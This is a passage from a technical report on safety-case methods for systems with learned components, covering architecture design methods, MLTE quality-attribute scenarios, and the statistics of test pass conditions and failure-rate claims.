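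A safety case could still use drivers. The architect assigns the lower-ranked requirements to elements later in the pass, and an author could treat the lower-ranked hazards the same way. The drivers would determine how to arrange the argument and which branches to develop first, while the hazard log would determine which claims must appear, including those that rank low.

Bishop and colleagues work in much this order. They derive the required safety properties from a hazard analysis, then go through eleven attributes, including timeliness, accuracy, availability and security, to make sure that the properties are complete. Whether an attribute matters to safety depends on the application. For a system that only gives advice, timeliness might be irrelevant to safety, whereas accuracy might be critical. The list is a helpful prompt, but it can't replace the hazard analysis, because none of the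 eleven attributes would readily lead anyone to think of a hazard such as an allergy.

Hawkins also saves effort by telling authors to pursue only significant challenges. This limits the number of objections to the argument but doesn't limit the number of hazards in it.

### Would the design loop make confirmation bias worse?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has criticised safety cases in several papers. Hawkins summarises her objections as confirmation bias (looking for evidence that supports a conclusion already reached and neglecting evidence against it), safety cases written after the system is finished, and safety cases that are merely paperwork. He finds the same criticisms in Haddon-Cave's report on the loss of a Nimrod aircraft, where Haddon-Cave insists that safety cases are "about managing risk, not assuming safety". Haddon-Cave did not oppose safety cases as such, and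 concluded that the aircraft would not have been lost if its safety case had been prepared with proper skill, care and attention.

The bias could enter Kelly's method when authors choose a strategy. At that step, SCSC tells them to ask what reasons there are for saying the claim is true and what statements would convince the reader. Neither question prompts them to consider how the claim might be false. SCSC does provide symbols for drawing challenges and a separate procedure for reviewing arguments, but an author could complete all six steps without using either.

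Hawkins replies that authors can correct these faults by changing the process, without a new notation. They should treat the main claim as something to investigate and challenge their own argument at every level. If they leave the challenges to reviewers, they will think only about what supports the claim while they write, and the challenges will come when the design is hard to change. Authors should also record the challenges they have answered, so that readers can see what they considered.

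This addresses the complaint about timing well, but it does less to address the complaint about bias, because the people who want the system approved also decide which challenges are significant. Independent review should help with that, but Hawkins reports no trial comparing safety cases written with and without the pauses.

Bloomfield and Rushby add a check on the evidence itself. One of the measures that they recommend, from the statistician I. J. Good, is

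log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

where C is the claim and E is the evidence. The top line is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and the bottom line is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. If they are equal, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the evidence lends the claim no support, however impressive it looks.

The garage-door scenario, which begins when the opener detects an obstacle, is a useful test of this. Suppose an engineer tests the door by sending the opener a detection signal, and a sound opener passes 99% of the time. An opener whose sensor misses obstacles would also pass 99% of the time, because the signal bypasses the sensor. The test therefore has a weight of 0 as evidence that the sensor detects obstacles. If the engineer instead put a dummy under the door, a sound opener might still pass 99% of the time, but the faulty one perhaps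 10%. The ratio of those pass rates would be 9.9, and the weight, which is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, would be about 1.

An architect who only tried to satisfy the drivers could easily choose the uninformative test, because it matches the scenario exactly. The architect picks a driver, looks for a pattern that meets it, and evaluates the result against the same driver, so the evaluation will miss the dangerous case if the driver omits it. An unmodified design loop would therefore probably make confirmation bias worse, although nobody appears to have measured this.

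Some features of Attribute-Driven Design would work against the bias. A response measure specifies in advance what would count as failure, so a bad result is harder to explain away. The table of patterns requires the architect to write down their disadvantages. Starting the safety case alongside the design would also reduce the pressure to defend a finished product. But all of these help only with requirements someone has already thought of.

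A template for safety cases should therefore include Hawkins's pause in every pass, after the architect has checked how requirements are allocated and before they choose another element. Someone other than the architect should propose at least some of the challenges.

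## Has architecture design been joined to safety argument before?

Engineers have tried several times to develop a system's architecture and its safety argument together, though only for conventional systems. The earliest described here dates from 2003. The attempts differ mainly in how the engineer decides what to design next.

### Bate and Kelly use arguments to compare designs

*Architectural considerations in the certification of modular systems* (Bate and Kelly, 2003) is about aircraft in which many functions share the same computers. Engineers can add functions or move them between computers, but a conventional safety case covers only one fixed configuration, so every change would require a new case.

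In their method, the engineer models the components and then, for each interaction between them, writes an argument in Goal Structuring Notation that the system will be dependable, easy to maintain and so on. Because the design is still open, the engineer can often support a claim in more than one way, and each way is a design option.

Bate and Kelly use a control loop as their example. A sensor takes a reading, a calculation turns it into a command, and an actuator carries out the command. A health monitor checks that the loop is behaving correctly and acts if it is not. The tasks run on a static schedule, with each task in a fixed slot in a repeating sequence. Bate and Kelly examine only the interaction between the calculation and the health monitor.

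One of the claims is that the system meets its timing requirements. Supporting it involves two choices:

| Choice | Option | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to meet the timing requirements | Use highly dependable components | The system needs no way of tolerating faults | Such components are hard to produce, and their dependability is hard to justify |
| | Tolerate timing errors | Individual components can be less dependable | Someone must show that the protection works against the expected failures |
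| How to detect errors, if the system tolerates them | The monitor relies on health information from the calculation | The monitor is simple | A failing component may misreport its own state |
| | The monitor observes the calculation's inputs and outputs | It is easier to protect the monitor from failures elsewhere | The monitor is more complex and may have to change when the calculation does |

The entries come from the argument. Each option's justification becomes its advantage, and anything the option assumes or needs another part of the safety case to establish becomes its disadvantage.

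The engineer then turns the lowest claims into questions about the proposed design. The timing argument produces ten questions, eight of which Bate and Kelly class as essential. For their control loop, they could answer only two of these, establishing that the static schedule is predictable and that techniques exist for verifying it. They needed more information to answer the other six.

The remaining two questions concern desirable features, and the answer to both is no. A static schedule doesn't cope gradually with tasks that overrun, and adding work means reallocating the slots. Bate and Kelly therefore recommend a schedule based on fixed priorities, though another objective might rule it out.

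The argument about maintenance affects the choice of health monitor. The details of the calculation may change, but its inputs and outputs should stay fairly stable, so Bate and Kelly advise building a monitor that mostly checks whether these values are within a valid range. This partly answers the objection that such a monitor may have to change whenever the calculation does.

In Bate and Kelly's method, the engineer bases the next design choice on questions that the current design answers badly or not at all, and deals with them before dividing the components further. Attribute-Driven Design has a similar step, in which the architect compares patterns in a table whose rows are drivers. Bate and Kelly's questions come from claims instead, so a reader can trace each one back to the part of the safety argument that depends on the answer. They intended the method for use within the Architecture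 Tradeoff Analysis Method, the Software Engineering Institute's review procedure. Their example shows where the questions come from, but six essential answers are missing, so it cannot show whether the method leads to a safer design.

### Matching the safety case to the architecture

Bate and Kelly also want the modules of the safety case to match the parts of the system as far as possible, so that engineers who replace a part can replace just its module. They illustrate this with two applications, A and B, on a shared platform. The safety case has a module for each application, one for the interactions between them, and one for the system as a whole. The effect of a change depends on what the developers alter:

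- If they rewrite A but it still meets the terms agreed with the other modules, only A's module needs revision.
- If A now interacts differently with B, the interaction module needs revision too.
- If they change how the platform manages memory, the applications may be able to interfere with each other in new ways, and all four modules may need revision.

The interaction module is needed because safety is "a whole system, rather than a 'sum of parts', property". Two applications that are each safe alone might still overwrite each other's memory or take each other's processor time. A failed computer might also flood a shared data connection with messages.

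Their outline of a full safety case for modular avionics has fourteen kinds of module. Several don't correspond to any component, including those on the correctness of the compilation process, the rules for combining applications, and the platform's behaviour during start-up and shutdown.

### Wu and Kelly start from what could go wrong

Wu and Kelly (2007), in *Towards Evidence-Based Architectural Design for Safety-Critical Software Applications*, credit Attribute-Driven Design with giving quality attributes an active role in design, but find that it offers "little practical guidance on how to address safety concerns". They had already compiled a set of safety tactics to extend the Software Engineering Institute's tactics, which covered six other attributes. They later sorted measures against failures into five groups: eliminating a failure, making it less likely, detecting it, resisting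 it, and minimising its effects.

To help architects choose among these measures, Wu and Kelly propose a process called Triple Peaks. The architect repeatedly works through three models:

- The *system model* describes what the system should do and how its parts do it.
- The *deviation model* describes how the system could depart from that behaviour.
- The *mitigation model* describes the possible measures against the most serious deviations.

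Each goal in the system model specifies an artefact, a context, a stimulus and a response, so it is close to a quality-attribute scenario. The architect then uses four guidewords to look for ways to violate the goal: the response doesn't happen when it should (*omission*), happens when it shouldn't (*commission*), comes at the wrong time (*timing*) or has the wrong value (*value*). Wu and Kelly call each violation an *anti-goal*. Next, the architect asks how each component that carries out the goal could fail, and traces each failure to the anti-goals it would cause.

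The garage-door scenario shows why both searches are useful. It begins when the opener detects an obstacle, so applying "omission" to it would reveal only a door that keeps moving after a detection. A search through the components should also find a sensor that misses the obstacle, if the architect has included the sensor.

Neither search replaces knowledge of the field. For an aircraft's brakes, one anti-goal is accidental braking during take-off, and its consequences depend on whether the aircraft has reached its decision speed, after which the pilot should normally continue the take-off. Wu and Kelly point out that formal logic alone could not have produced this distinction.

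### The wheel-brake example

Wu and Kelly apply Triple Peaks to a wheel-braking system from an aviation industry guideline. The pilot presses a pedal, a control unit sends a command, valves open, and the brakes engage. They identify eight anti-goals and fourteen main ways a failure could lead to them. They rate one anti-goal as hazardous rather than catastrophic because the pilot would notice the problem and could still slow the aircraft with spoilers and reverse thrust.

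They then estimate the probability of each initial failure. Three of their estimates show how different the sources are:

| Failure | Probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot fails to press the pedal | 0.0000015 | A model of human error |
| The power supply fails | 0.0000001 | Historical data |
| The control software contains a fault | 0.0025 | A model that predicts defects from facts about the project, because there are no failure data yet |

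A Bayesian network combines the estimates, calculating the probability of an outcome from the probabilities of its causes. The resulting probability of losing all wheel braking is 0.0007846. The target that Wu and Kelly take from civil aviation is 0.0000001, so the design misses it by a factor of nearly 8,000.

Most of this figure comes from the software. Wu and Kelly assume that if the software is faulty, there is a 30% chance that the control unit fails to send the brake command. The contribution of software faults is therefore about

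0.0025 × 0.3 = 0.00075

or 96% of the total. Both numbers are soft, since one comes from a general model and the other is an assumption. Wu and Kelly say that the estimates are "by no means precise" and that their purpose is to rank the risks. The ranking is fairly robust. If the true probability of a software fault were ten times lower, software would still be the largest contributor, and the design would still miss the target by a factor of about 1,000.

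In Triple Peaks, the ranking of risks determines the next design choice. In the braking system, the three leading risks are faults in the control software, failures of the control unit's input and output hardware, and failures of its processor. The architect could simplify the software, test it more rigorously, follow a stricter standard, or run several versions with different designs. Wu and Kelly choose to simplify it because it has few inputs and they expect engineers could then verify it. To address the hardware failures, they duplicate the processors, compare the outputs, and restart a processor after a temporary fault. These measures create new ways to fail, such as both processors failing at once, so the architect updates the deviation model and repeats the process.

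Wu and Kelly give no probability for the improved design, so the example doesn't show that the brakes would meet the target. If the 30% assumption still held, the probability of a software fault would have to fall from 0.0025 to about 0.0000003 to meet the target, even if nothing else could fail. Such a low figure would be very hard to justify with evidence.

Even so, the process suggests a way to address the hazards that a handful of drivers leaves out. In each cycle, the architect works on only a few of the riskiest failures, perhaps three. The rest remain in the deviation model, and the cycles continue until the architect has dealt sufficiently with every anti-goal. The safety argument grows in parallel. For example, if the analysis shows that a late brake command is dangerous, its author adds a claim about timing to the argument.

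The evidence that Triple Peaks works is limited. Wu and Kelly applied it themselves to several medium-sized cases. They compared it with the standard aviation process by discussing the differences, without measuring the results. They also report that they had no software tool to integrate the techniques.

### Turning hazards into scenarios

In *Architecture Level Qualitative Reasoning About Safety*, Im, Vullam and McGregor stay closer to the Software Engineering Institute's techniques. They write a six-part scenario for each hazard, then use a fault tree to find which unmet quality requirements could turn the hazard into an accident. For a fire alarm, the cause might be poor reliability, if the software fails to recognise a fire, or poor availability, if the alarm is out of service.

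The architect then writes an ordinary scenario with a threshold for each of these attributes, and uses an existing analysis method for that attribute to check whether the scenario passes or fails. The architect ranks the scenarios by the probability and severity of an accident, and the highest-ranked failure determines what to change next.

These derived scenarios are testable mainly because they set thresholds. In the general form of the safety scenario, the "response" is that the system fails and harms the user, and the "response measure" is the impact of the failure. This describes an accident but sets no requirement that anyone could test.

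Im and colleagues acknowledge that their technique doesn't cover functional problems, which are failures that don't come from an unmet quality requirement. Gleirscher and Kugele (2019), in *Assurance of System Safety*, give an example of such a failure: a mobile robot that cannot stop early enough for moving obstacles because nobody gave it that function. It could kill someone while all its components worked as designed.

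### Choosing a design for the evidence it will provide

In *assurance based development*, a method from the University of Virginia, developers build a system and its assurance case together, basing each design choice on the claim that the case must make about each component. According to Graydon, Knight and Strunk (2007), in *Assurance Based Development of Critical Systems*, developers can then save expensive techniques, such as formal verification, for the components whose claims require them, and can discover early that a claim will be hard to support. The Virginia team cited version 2.0 of Attribute-Driven Design in 2007, but used the assurance case, rather than a list of drivers, to guide the architecture.

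For the garage door, this might mean choosing a slower detection algorithm over one that is faster on average, because engineers can prove that the slower one always finishes in time.

Graydon and Knight later used the approach to develop control software for a prototype artificial heart pump (*Software Process Synthesis in Assurance Based Development*, 2009). They added a *success argument*, which records why the developers believe the project will produce a system that demonstrably meets its goals, on time and within budget. A safety case has no obvious place for this argument, but including it could keep a team from choosing a safe design that they cannot afford to prove safe.

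*Assurance-driven design*, which has the same initials as Attribute-Driven Design, goes a step further. Its developers decide how they will justify a design step before they decide what the step is. Hall and Rapanotti, in *Assurance-driven design in Problem Oriented Engineering* (2009), treat design as solving a problem with three parts: the context W, the requirement R and the solution S. The task is to find an S that satisfies R in W. Each step replaces a problem with smaller ones and needs a justification, J. If there are *n* smaller problems, and AA₁ to AAₙ are the arguments that their solutions are adequate, the argument for the whole solution is

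AA₁ ∧ AA₂ ∧ … ∧ AAₙ ∧ J

where ∧ means "and". J does much the same job as Bloomfield and Rushby's side-claim, because it connects the adequacy of the parts to the adequacy of the whole.

Developers therefore start from a justification that the people approving the system would accept, and use it to guide the next design choice. Hall and Rapanotti compare this to deciding that a stainless-steel fan oven would be fashionable and then looking for one to buy. If the approvers reject a step, the developers go back and try another, keeping the abandoned branch as a record of what they considered.

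The work is finished when the argument convinces the people who must approve it. This standard is risky for a safety case because a regulator could accept a bad argument, and developers who choose the justification first may look only for evidence that fits it. Independent challenges like those Hawkins recommends would be especially important.

Hall and Rapanotti first applied the approach to a safety-critical aircraft subsystem, where only the regulator needed convincing. Their later, longer example is a part-time research degree taught at a distance, a project that Rapanotti managed and that had to satisfy more than 50 people. They report that senior managers without technical training could follow the diagrams, and that seeking approval early made a later rejection much less likely. This is evidence that the approach helps to win approval, but it provides little evidence of whether the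 approach would reveal that a system was unsafe.

### The gap that remains

Gleirscher and Kugele surveyed about two decades of research on reusable patterns for designing safety-critical systems and for arguing that those systems are safe. They found a lack of research on how these patterns improve claims about system safety, and too little on how to divide system safety into separate local concerns, which a template for safety cases would have to do. The survey dates from 2019, so later work may have narrowed these gaps.

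A limited search found no published safety case for an AI system built with Attribute-Driven Design, though one may exist. The only work it found that discusses both the method and assurance cases was by Wu and Kelly and by the Virginia team, and all of it concerns conventional software.

Applying these methods to AI would not be simple. In the wheel-brake example, the architect can list the ways each component fails. A valve, for instance, can stick open, stick closed or leak. Nobody has a comparable list for the inside of a neural network. The four guidewords would still apply to its outputs, which can be missing, unwanted, late or wrong, but an architect would also need to know which inputs cause those failures and how often they occur.

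## Can a safety requirement on a learned component be written as a quality-attribute scenario?

Some safety requirements on a learned component can be written as quality-attribute scenarios. Scenarios suit requirements on the component's speed, memory use, or accuracy on inputs with a known fault, such as blurred photographs. They are less suitable for requirements that depend on judgement, because whoever writes a scenario must state the right response in advance, and nobody has a complete definition of a pedestrian or of harmful advice.

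### From scenario to test case

The Software Engineering Institute has adapted quality-attribute scenarios to machine learning. In *Using Quality Attribute Scenarios for ML Model Test Case Generation*, Brower-Sinning, Lewis and colleagues (2024) argue that testers focus on a model's performance and often neglect what the surrounding system requires of it. Failures then appear late, when engineers integrate or deploy the model. To catch them earlier, the researchers turn each scenario into a test case.

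Their example is a model that identifies flowers for visitors to a botanical garden. One of its requirements concerns blurred photographs:

| Scenario part | Blurred photographs | Use in the test case |
|---|---|---|
| Source of stimulus | The flower identification application | Test data |
| Stimulus | A blurry picture taken at the garden | Test data |
| Environment | Normal operations | Context |
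| Artifact | The model | The thing under test |
| Response | The model identifies the flower | Measurement |
| Response measure | It is right as often as with clear pictures | Pass condition |

The same model has other requirements:

- It must identify flowers correctly at least 90% of the time in every section of the garden.
- It must do as well on pictures that have lost a colour channel (the red, green or blue part of the image) as on complete ones.
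- It must run on the cheap devices that the garden lends to visitors, which have limited CPU power, 512 MB of memory and 128 GB of disk space, without errors for lack of resources.

All of these suit the scenario form, because a tester can blur a picture, delete a colour channel or borrow one of the devices. None of them concerns safety, and the 90% requirement would be a poor substitute for a safety requirement. Suppose 10 of the 200 test pictures from one section show poisonous plants. A model could misidentify all 10, get 10 harmless flowers wrong as well, and still score 90%. A safety scenario would need a poisonous plant as its stimulus and a separate pass condition.

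### How the institute's tool works now

The institute has built this approach into MLTE (pronounced "melt", for Machine Learning Test and Evaluation), an open-source process and software package that began as a joint project with the US Army. *MLTEing Models* (Maffey, Dotterrer and colleagues, 2023) described it before any empirical evaluation was complete. MLTE is still under active development and is now at version 2.7.0.

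In MLTE, the model's developers first negotiate with the people who will depend on the model, and they record their agreement on a *negotiation card*. The developers train a model and test it until it beats an agreed baseline. Then the group negotiates again and writes scenarios for everything else the system needs from the model. The developers write test cases for those scenarios, and the MLTE software compares the results with the pass conditions and produces a report.

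The MLTE card has fields for much of what a safety case author would want to know about a learned component, including the model's goals, its intended users, each dataset's origin and labelling method, and the risks of false positives and false negatives. If the team cannot measure a goal directly, they must choose a proxy and justify why it will reliably predict success. That justification is close to the side-claim that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. The card has no field for a scenario's artifact, presumably because the artifact is always the model. A requirement on a guard that checks the model's outputs therefore has no obvious place on the card.

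Each test case has a name, a goal, a threshold, a measurement and a link to a scenario on the card. The MLTE documentation gives an example that passes if accuracy is at least 0.98. A person can judge results that the software cannot check.

The risks on the card have no such link to test cases. A team could record that a false negative might kill someone and then write no scenario about it. For a safety case, it would be sensible to require that every serious risk on the card have at least one scenario or a written reason for having none.

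Another weakness is that stakeholders who are dissatisfied with the results may negotiate again over whether the requirements were realistic. If they lower a threshold, the safety case's author must revise every claim that depends on it, as in Kelly's method.

Brower-Sinning and colleagues report that users in one organisation said the approach helped them test more than model performance and find failures early. The researchers did not compare these users with a similar team working without scenarios, so the benefits may have come from the scenarios, the meetings, or more time spent on testing.

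### The pass conditions need more statistics

A model can reach a required score by chance even if its true accuracy is lower. If it identifies 180 of 200 pictures correctly, it meets the 90% requirement exactly, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true accuracies reasonably compatible with that result, runs from about 85% to 93%. A model with a true accuracy of 87% would get 180 or more right about one time in eight.

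For a safety claim, the team should pass the model only if the result would be unlikely from a model that just missed the requirement. With 200 pictures, the model would need to get at least 188 right. A model with a true accuracy of 90% or less would do that well at most about 3 times in 100. MLTE can accommodate this rule because developers can supply their own measurement, so they could compare the lower end of the confidence interval with the threshold instead of the raw score.

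The requirement applies to each section of the garden separately, so each section needs enough pictures. If the team divided 200 pictures equally among ten sections, each section would have only 20. A model that got 18 of those right would also score 90%, but the interval would run from about 70% to 97%.

The pass condition for blurred pictures has a different problem, which is that a component can pass without being equally accurate on blurred and clear pictures. Brower-Sinning and colleagues compare the two with a Wilcoxon rank-sum test and count it as a pass if the difference is not significant. Togaware's *Wilcoxon Rank Sum Test* explains that the test assumes the two distributions are the same and rejects that assumption if the p-value is below 0.05. A higher p-value means only that the data did not rule out the assumption, and the fewer pictures the team uses, the easier it is to pass.

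The table shows what would happen with three sets of invented results:

| Pictures of each kind | Correct when clear | Correct when blurred | Approximate p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 80% | 0.16 | Pass |
| 500 | 90% | 80% | 0.00001 | Fail |
| 10,000 | 90% | 89% | 0.02 | Fail |

A drop of ten percentage points passes if the team tests few pictures, even though a drop of one point fails if it tests many. This gives developers who want a pass a reason to collect as little data as possible.

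An *equivalence test* reverses this incentive. The team first states the largest difference it would accept, say five percentage points. The model passes only if the data rule out a true difference that large or larger. To check this, the team can calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and see whether all of it lies within five points of zero.

With 500 pictures of each kind and scores of 90% and 89%, the interval would run from about −2 to +4 points, so the model would pass. With 50 pictures of each kind, it would fail even if both scores were 90%, because the interval would extend almost ten points either way. If the blurred pictures are copies of the clear ones, the team should use a paired version of the test.

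Someone has to choose the margin and, for a safety requirement, justify it based on the hazard. The team also needs a separate accuracy requirement for clear pictures. Otherwise, a model that identified only a tenth of the flowers, blurred or not, would pass.

### Which attributes can a model developer test?

The institute's researchers have since compiled a list of attributes for teams to consider when writing scenarios. In *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026) began with 163 attributes from three international standards and two earlier studies, one from the travel company Booking.com. They then merged duplicates, which left 80 groups.

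Four of the researchers, two from software engineering and two from data science, then sorted the groups by where they could be tested. They judged that 44 could be tested on the learned component and that 65 belong to the whole system but place requirements on the component. Forty groups were in both categories. The other 25 of the 65 affect what the component must do, but its developer cannot test them alone. Another ten groups concern only the system.

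Co-existence, a system attribute, means sharing hardware with other products without harming their performance. A model developer cannot test this without the other products, but the system's architect can derive requirements from it that the developer can test, such as a limit on the model's memory use.

The researchers initially agreed only moderately on the sorting, scoring 0.539 and 0.541 on two versions of the kappa statistic, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They settled their differences by discussion. If specialists disagree this much about where an attribute can be tested, a safety case author should record the decision and the reason for it.

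The researchers then wrote definitions for the 44 groups that could be tested on the component, and merged further, leaving 30 attributes in seven categories. They removed trustworthiness because they judged it to be a composite of several other attributes.

To validate the list, they surveyed 22 people from a government technology centre, a research institute and a large industrial organisation. The respondents gave 128 answers when asked which properties they test or should test. Accuracy and similar measures were by far the most common, at about 19%, and most other properties came up only once or twice. All 22 agreed, 15 of them strongly, that considering quality attributes during testing reveals problems that would otherwise go undetected until the model was in use. This is a small group's opinion, and more than half had done no more than read about quality attributes. The survey is reasonable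 evidence that testers neglect attributes other than accuracy, but nobody measured whether the list helps them find more problems.

### Where safety appears in the lists

Lewis and colleagues include safety as "Health and Safety Risk Consideration", one of six attributes in a category called Responsible AI. They define it as the component's ability to mitigate the risk its results pose to the health and safety of "system users". This is too narrow for a safety case. If a hospital used a language model to answer nurses' questions about medicines, the nurses would be the users, and the definition would leave out the patients.

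The researchers also treat this attribute as testable on the component, which is only partly true. A developer can measure how often the model gives wrong doses, but to say how much risk this creates, they also need to know about the rest of the hospital, such as whether a pharmacist checks each dose before the patient receives it.

The survey's respondents disagreed about how important it is to test the Responsible AI attributes, and more of them rated these attributes unimportant than rated any other attributes so. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the respondents may have thought the tests weren't worth the difficulty, or assumed someone else would deal with these issues. Either way, an architect who chose drivers by asking such a group to vote could easily leave out the safety requirements.

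ISO/IEC 25059, the international standard for the quality of AI systems, gives safety even less attention. ISO (2023) extends a general software standard, ISO/IEC 25010, with attributes such as robustness, transparency and user controllability, but it does not add safety. The closest addition is intervenability, which the draft from ISO (2022) defines as how far an operator can intervene in time "to prevent harm or hazard". Intervenability is useful for safety, but it concerns the operator's control over the system, not whether the learned component behaves safely.

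Some of the draft standard's definitions could not serve as requirements. It defines robustness as the degree to which a system maintains its performance "under any circumstances", which no tester could check. Lewis and colleagues define it for *specified* fault modes or conditions, and a team can write a scenario for each of those. The draft is more realistic about correctness, where it states that machine-learning systems do not usually give correct results in all observed circumstances.

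According to arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a summary of the final draft, the standard's forthcoming second edition will include safety as a main product characteristic without adding anything AI-specific to that characteristic. The general standard already divides safety into parts, including *fail safe*, which *ISO 25010* describes as the ability to return to a safe condition after a failure. This fits a scenario well when the failure is a crash, which software can detect. If a model gives a wrong answer in the normal format and at the normal speed, nothing signals a failure, so the safe response may never begin.

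### A scenario needs a right answer

In the garage-door scenario, the response is that the door halts or reopens, and anyone can see whether it has. If a camera and a learned component replaced the door's sensor, and the response became "the component recognises a person", the architect would have to decide whether "a person" includes a child under a blanket, an arm reaching under the door, or a reflection in a car window. No list of rules, however long, would settle every case.

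In practice, the team replaces the definition with labelled examples. Labellers mark the people in a set of pictures, and the tester measures how often the component agrees with their labels. This produces a usable score, but it measures agreement with the labels. If the labellers overlooked 2% of the people because they were partly hidden, a component that matched the labels perfectly would score 100% and still miss those people.

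A safety case should therefore treat the instructions to the labellers as part of the requirement. MLTE's negotiation card records the labelling method, and its example is "Hand labeled by a single domain expert", which makes one person's judgement the standard of correctness. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) builds on the card and scenarios to specify requirements for the labelling itself. Several of Lewis and colleagues' respondents also said that the right answers are difficult to establish, particularly for language models.

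Harmful advice is harder still, because whether advice does harm depends on who receives it and what they do next. *AgentArcEval* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides eleven general scenarios for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Each scenario had to describe a situation from a real deployment and have six parts, so that someone could verify its outcome objectively. In the safety scenario, a user, an external system or a monitor detects potentially unsafe behaviour, and the agent refuses, halts or alerts a human. One of the response measures is the "percentage of unsafe events avoided", but the paper does not define an unsafe event.

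This scenario also has the same fault as the garage-door example, because it begins with a detection. Suppose a monitor detects 200 unsafe events and the agent stops 196 of them. The team would report that it avoided 98% of unsafe events. If another 100 events went unnoticed, the true figure would be 65%, and nothing in the scenario would lead the team to look for them.

Lu and colleagues expect architects to turn general scenarios into specific ones. They did so for Luna, an assistant for Australian tax professionals, but covered only seven of the eleven attributes and left out safety. Their scenarios for Luna still show how much the form depends on a known right answer. Luna must repeat an earlier answer in under one second, which a tester can time. At least 95% of its legal references must be correct, which a tester can check against the tax office's database. It must also give relevant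 responses with at least 95% accuracy, but the tester needs an expert to decide what is relevant.

### Which safety requirements fit?

The hospital's medicine assistant could have requirements of all these kinds. The examples below are invented. The formulary is the hospital's official list of medicines and doses.

| Requirement on the model | Does it fit a scenario? | What the tester would check | What remains uncertain |
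|---|---|---|---|
| It answers urgent questions within five seconds | Yes | Response times under the expected load | Whether the answers are right |
| It gives the correct maximum dose for every medicine in the formulary | Yes | Its answers against the formulary | Whether it would answer differently worded questions correctly |
| It gives no harmful advice | Only through a proxy | Pharmacists' ratings of its replies to a sample of real questions | Whether the ratings predict actual harm |
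| It declines questions that it cannot answer reliably | Only through a proxy | How often it declines a prepared set of such questions | Whether the prepared questions resemble the ones nurses will ask |
| It causes no harm in situations that nobody foresaw | No | Nothing, because nobody can prepare the stimulus | Everything |

The dose requirement can be written as a scenario because the formulary already contains the right answers. An author can often extract a narrow requirement like this from a vague one. For example, "no harmful advice" includes "no dose above the maximum". Testing the narrower requirement separately leaves the pharmacists less to judge, but they are still needed because a reply with a safe dose could recommend the wrong medicine.

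A proxy can be good evidence, provided the safety case includes the claims that connect it to the original requirement. For the pharmacists' ratings, those claims are that the sample resembles the questions nurses will ask, that the pharmacists can recognise dangerous advice in writing, and that they apply the same standard. MLTE's *Creating a new Demo* includes a similar proxy, in which the software must log an error when it receives data unlike the data it was built for. The tester supplies some unusual images, but passing shows only that the software detects unusual images of that sort.

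Designers can sometimes make a requirement easier to define by changing the surroundings. If a factory robot must stop for people, the factory could require everyone near it to wear a vest with a particular pattern. The component would then have to recognise the vest, which is much easier to specify than a person. The safety case would also need to claim that nobody enters the area without a vest, and the factory could support that claim with a locked gate and a sensor.

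The requirement about unforeseen situations has no such solution. One of Lewis and colleagues' respondents described the risks of machine-learning systems as "unknown unknowns", with a potentially uncountable set of failures. An author cannot write a scenario for a stimulus that nobody has thought of, but the designers can limit what the model can do when one occurs. The hospital could deny the model access to the system for ordering medicines. That requirement is easy to write as a scenario in which the ordering system rejects every order the model tries to place.

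## What does a passed test show when behaviour is learned?

A passed test shows how one version of a model behaved on particular inputs while someone was testing it. A safety case usually has to claim that the model will also behave well on inputs nobody tested, in ordinary use, and after its developer updates it.

Suppose a tester asks the hospital's medicine assistant 300 questions about maximum doses, and it answers them all correctly. If the assistant were a conventional program that looked up doses in the formulary, an engineer could read the code and see that the same few lines handle every medicine, so the 300 correct answers would be good evidence about the remaining medicines. Nobody can read a language model this way, so the claim about the remaining medicines has to rest on statistics.

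### How many clean tests does a claim need?

Let p be the probability that the model answers a question wrongly. If the questions are independent, the probability of getting n of them all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the answer is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

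| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |
| 30,000 | About 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

"95% confidence" means that a model with a failure rate above the limit would produce a clean run less than one time in 20. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the tested model's failure rate is below the limit.

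Running 30,000 tests may be practical for maximum doses, because software can compare the answers with the formulary. Testing for harmful advice requires a pharmacist to read each reply, which would take 1,000 hours for 30,000 replies at two minutes each.

The rule also requires the tester to choose the number of tests in advance and count every failure, and these conditions are easy to break. With one failure in 300 tests, the limit rises to about 1.6%, and claiming 1% while allowing for one failure would take about 470 tests. Developers who adjust the model after each failed run and try again are also more likely to get a pass by chance. If ten successive versions all had a true failure rate of 1%, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one passed 300 tests without a failure.

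The tests must also be independent. Suppose the 300 questions ask for the maximum doses of only 30 medicines, each in ten wordings, and the model gets either all ten wordings right or all ten wrong. The tester then has 30 independent tests, which support a limit of about 10% on the failure rate.

### Weighting failures by how often each input occurs

The rule of three applies to questions drawn at random from those that nurses will actually ask. Engineers describe the mix of inputs with an *operational profile*, which records how often each kind occurs in use. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses such a profile to estimate the probability that a model misclassifies a random input.

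In its simplest form, the calculation divides the inputs into k kinds. If kind i makes up a share pᵢ of the inputs and the model fails on a fraction λᵢ of them, the overall failure rate is

λ = p₁λ₁ + p₂λ₂ + … + pₖλₖ

The table applies this to the medicine assistant, with invented figures for two wards.

| Kind of question | Wrong answers | Share of questions, adult ward | Share of questions, children's ward |
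|---|---|---|---|
| Adult doses | 0.1% | 90% | 10% |
| Children's doses | 1% | 9% | 85% |
| Unusual combinations of medicines | 20% | 1% | 5% |
| **Overall wrong answers** | | **0.38%** | **1.86%** |

On the adult ward, questions about unusual combinations cause more than half of the errors, but a random sample of 300 questions would include only about three of them. The model would answer all 300 correctly about one time in three. It would be better to test a few hundred questions of each kind and combine the results with the formula. If errors about combinations are also the most dangerous, they need their own claim, as the poisonous plants do in the botanical garden.

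Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, turns the same idea into a condition for acceptance:

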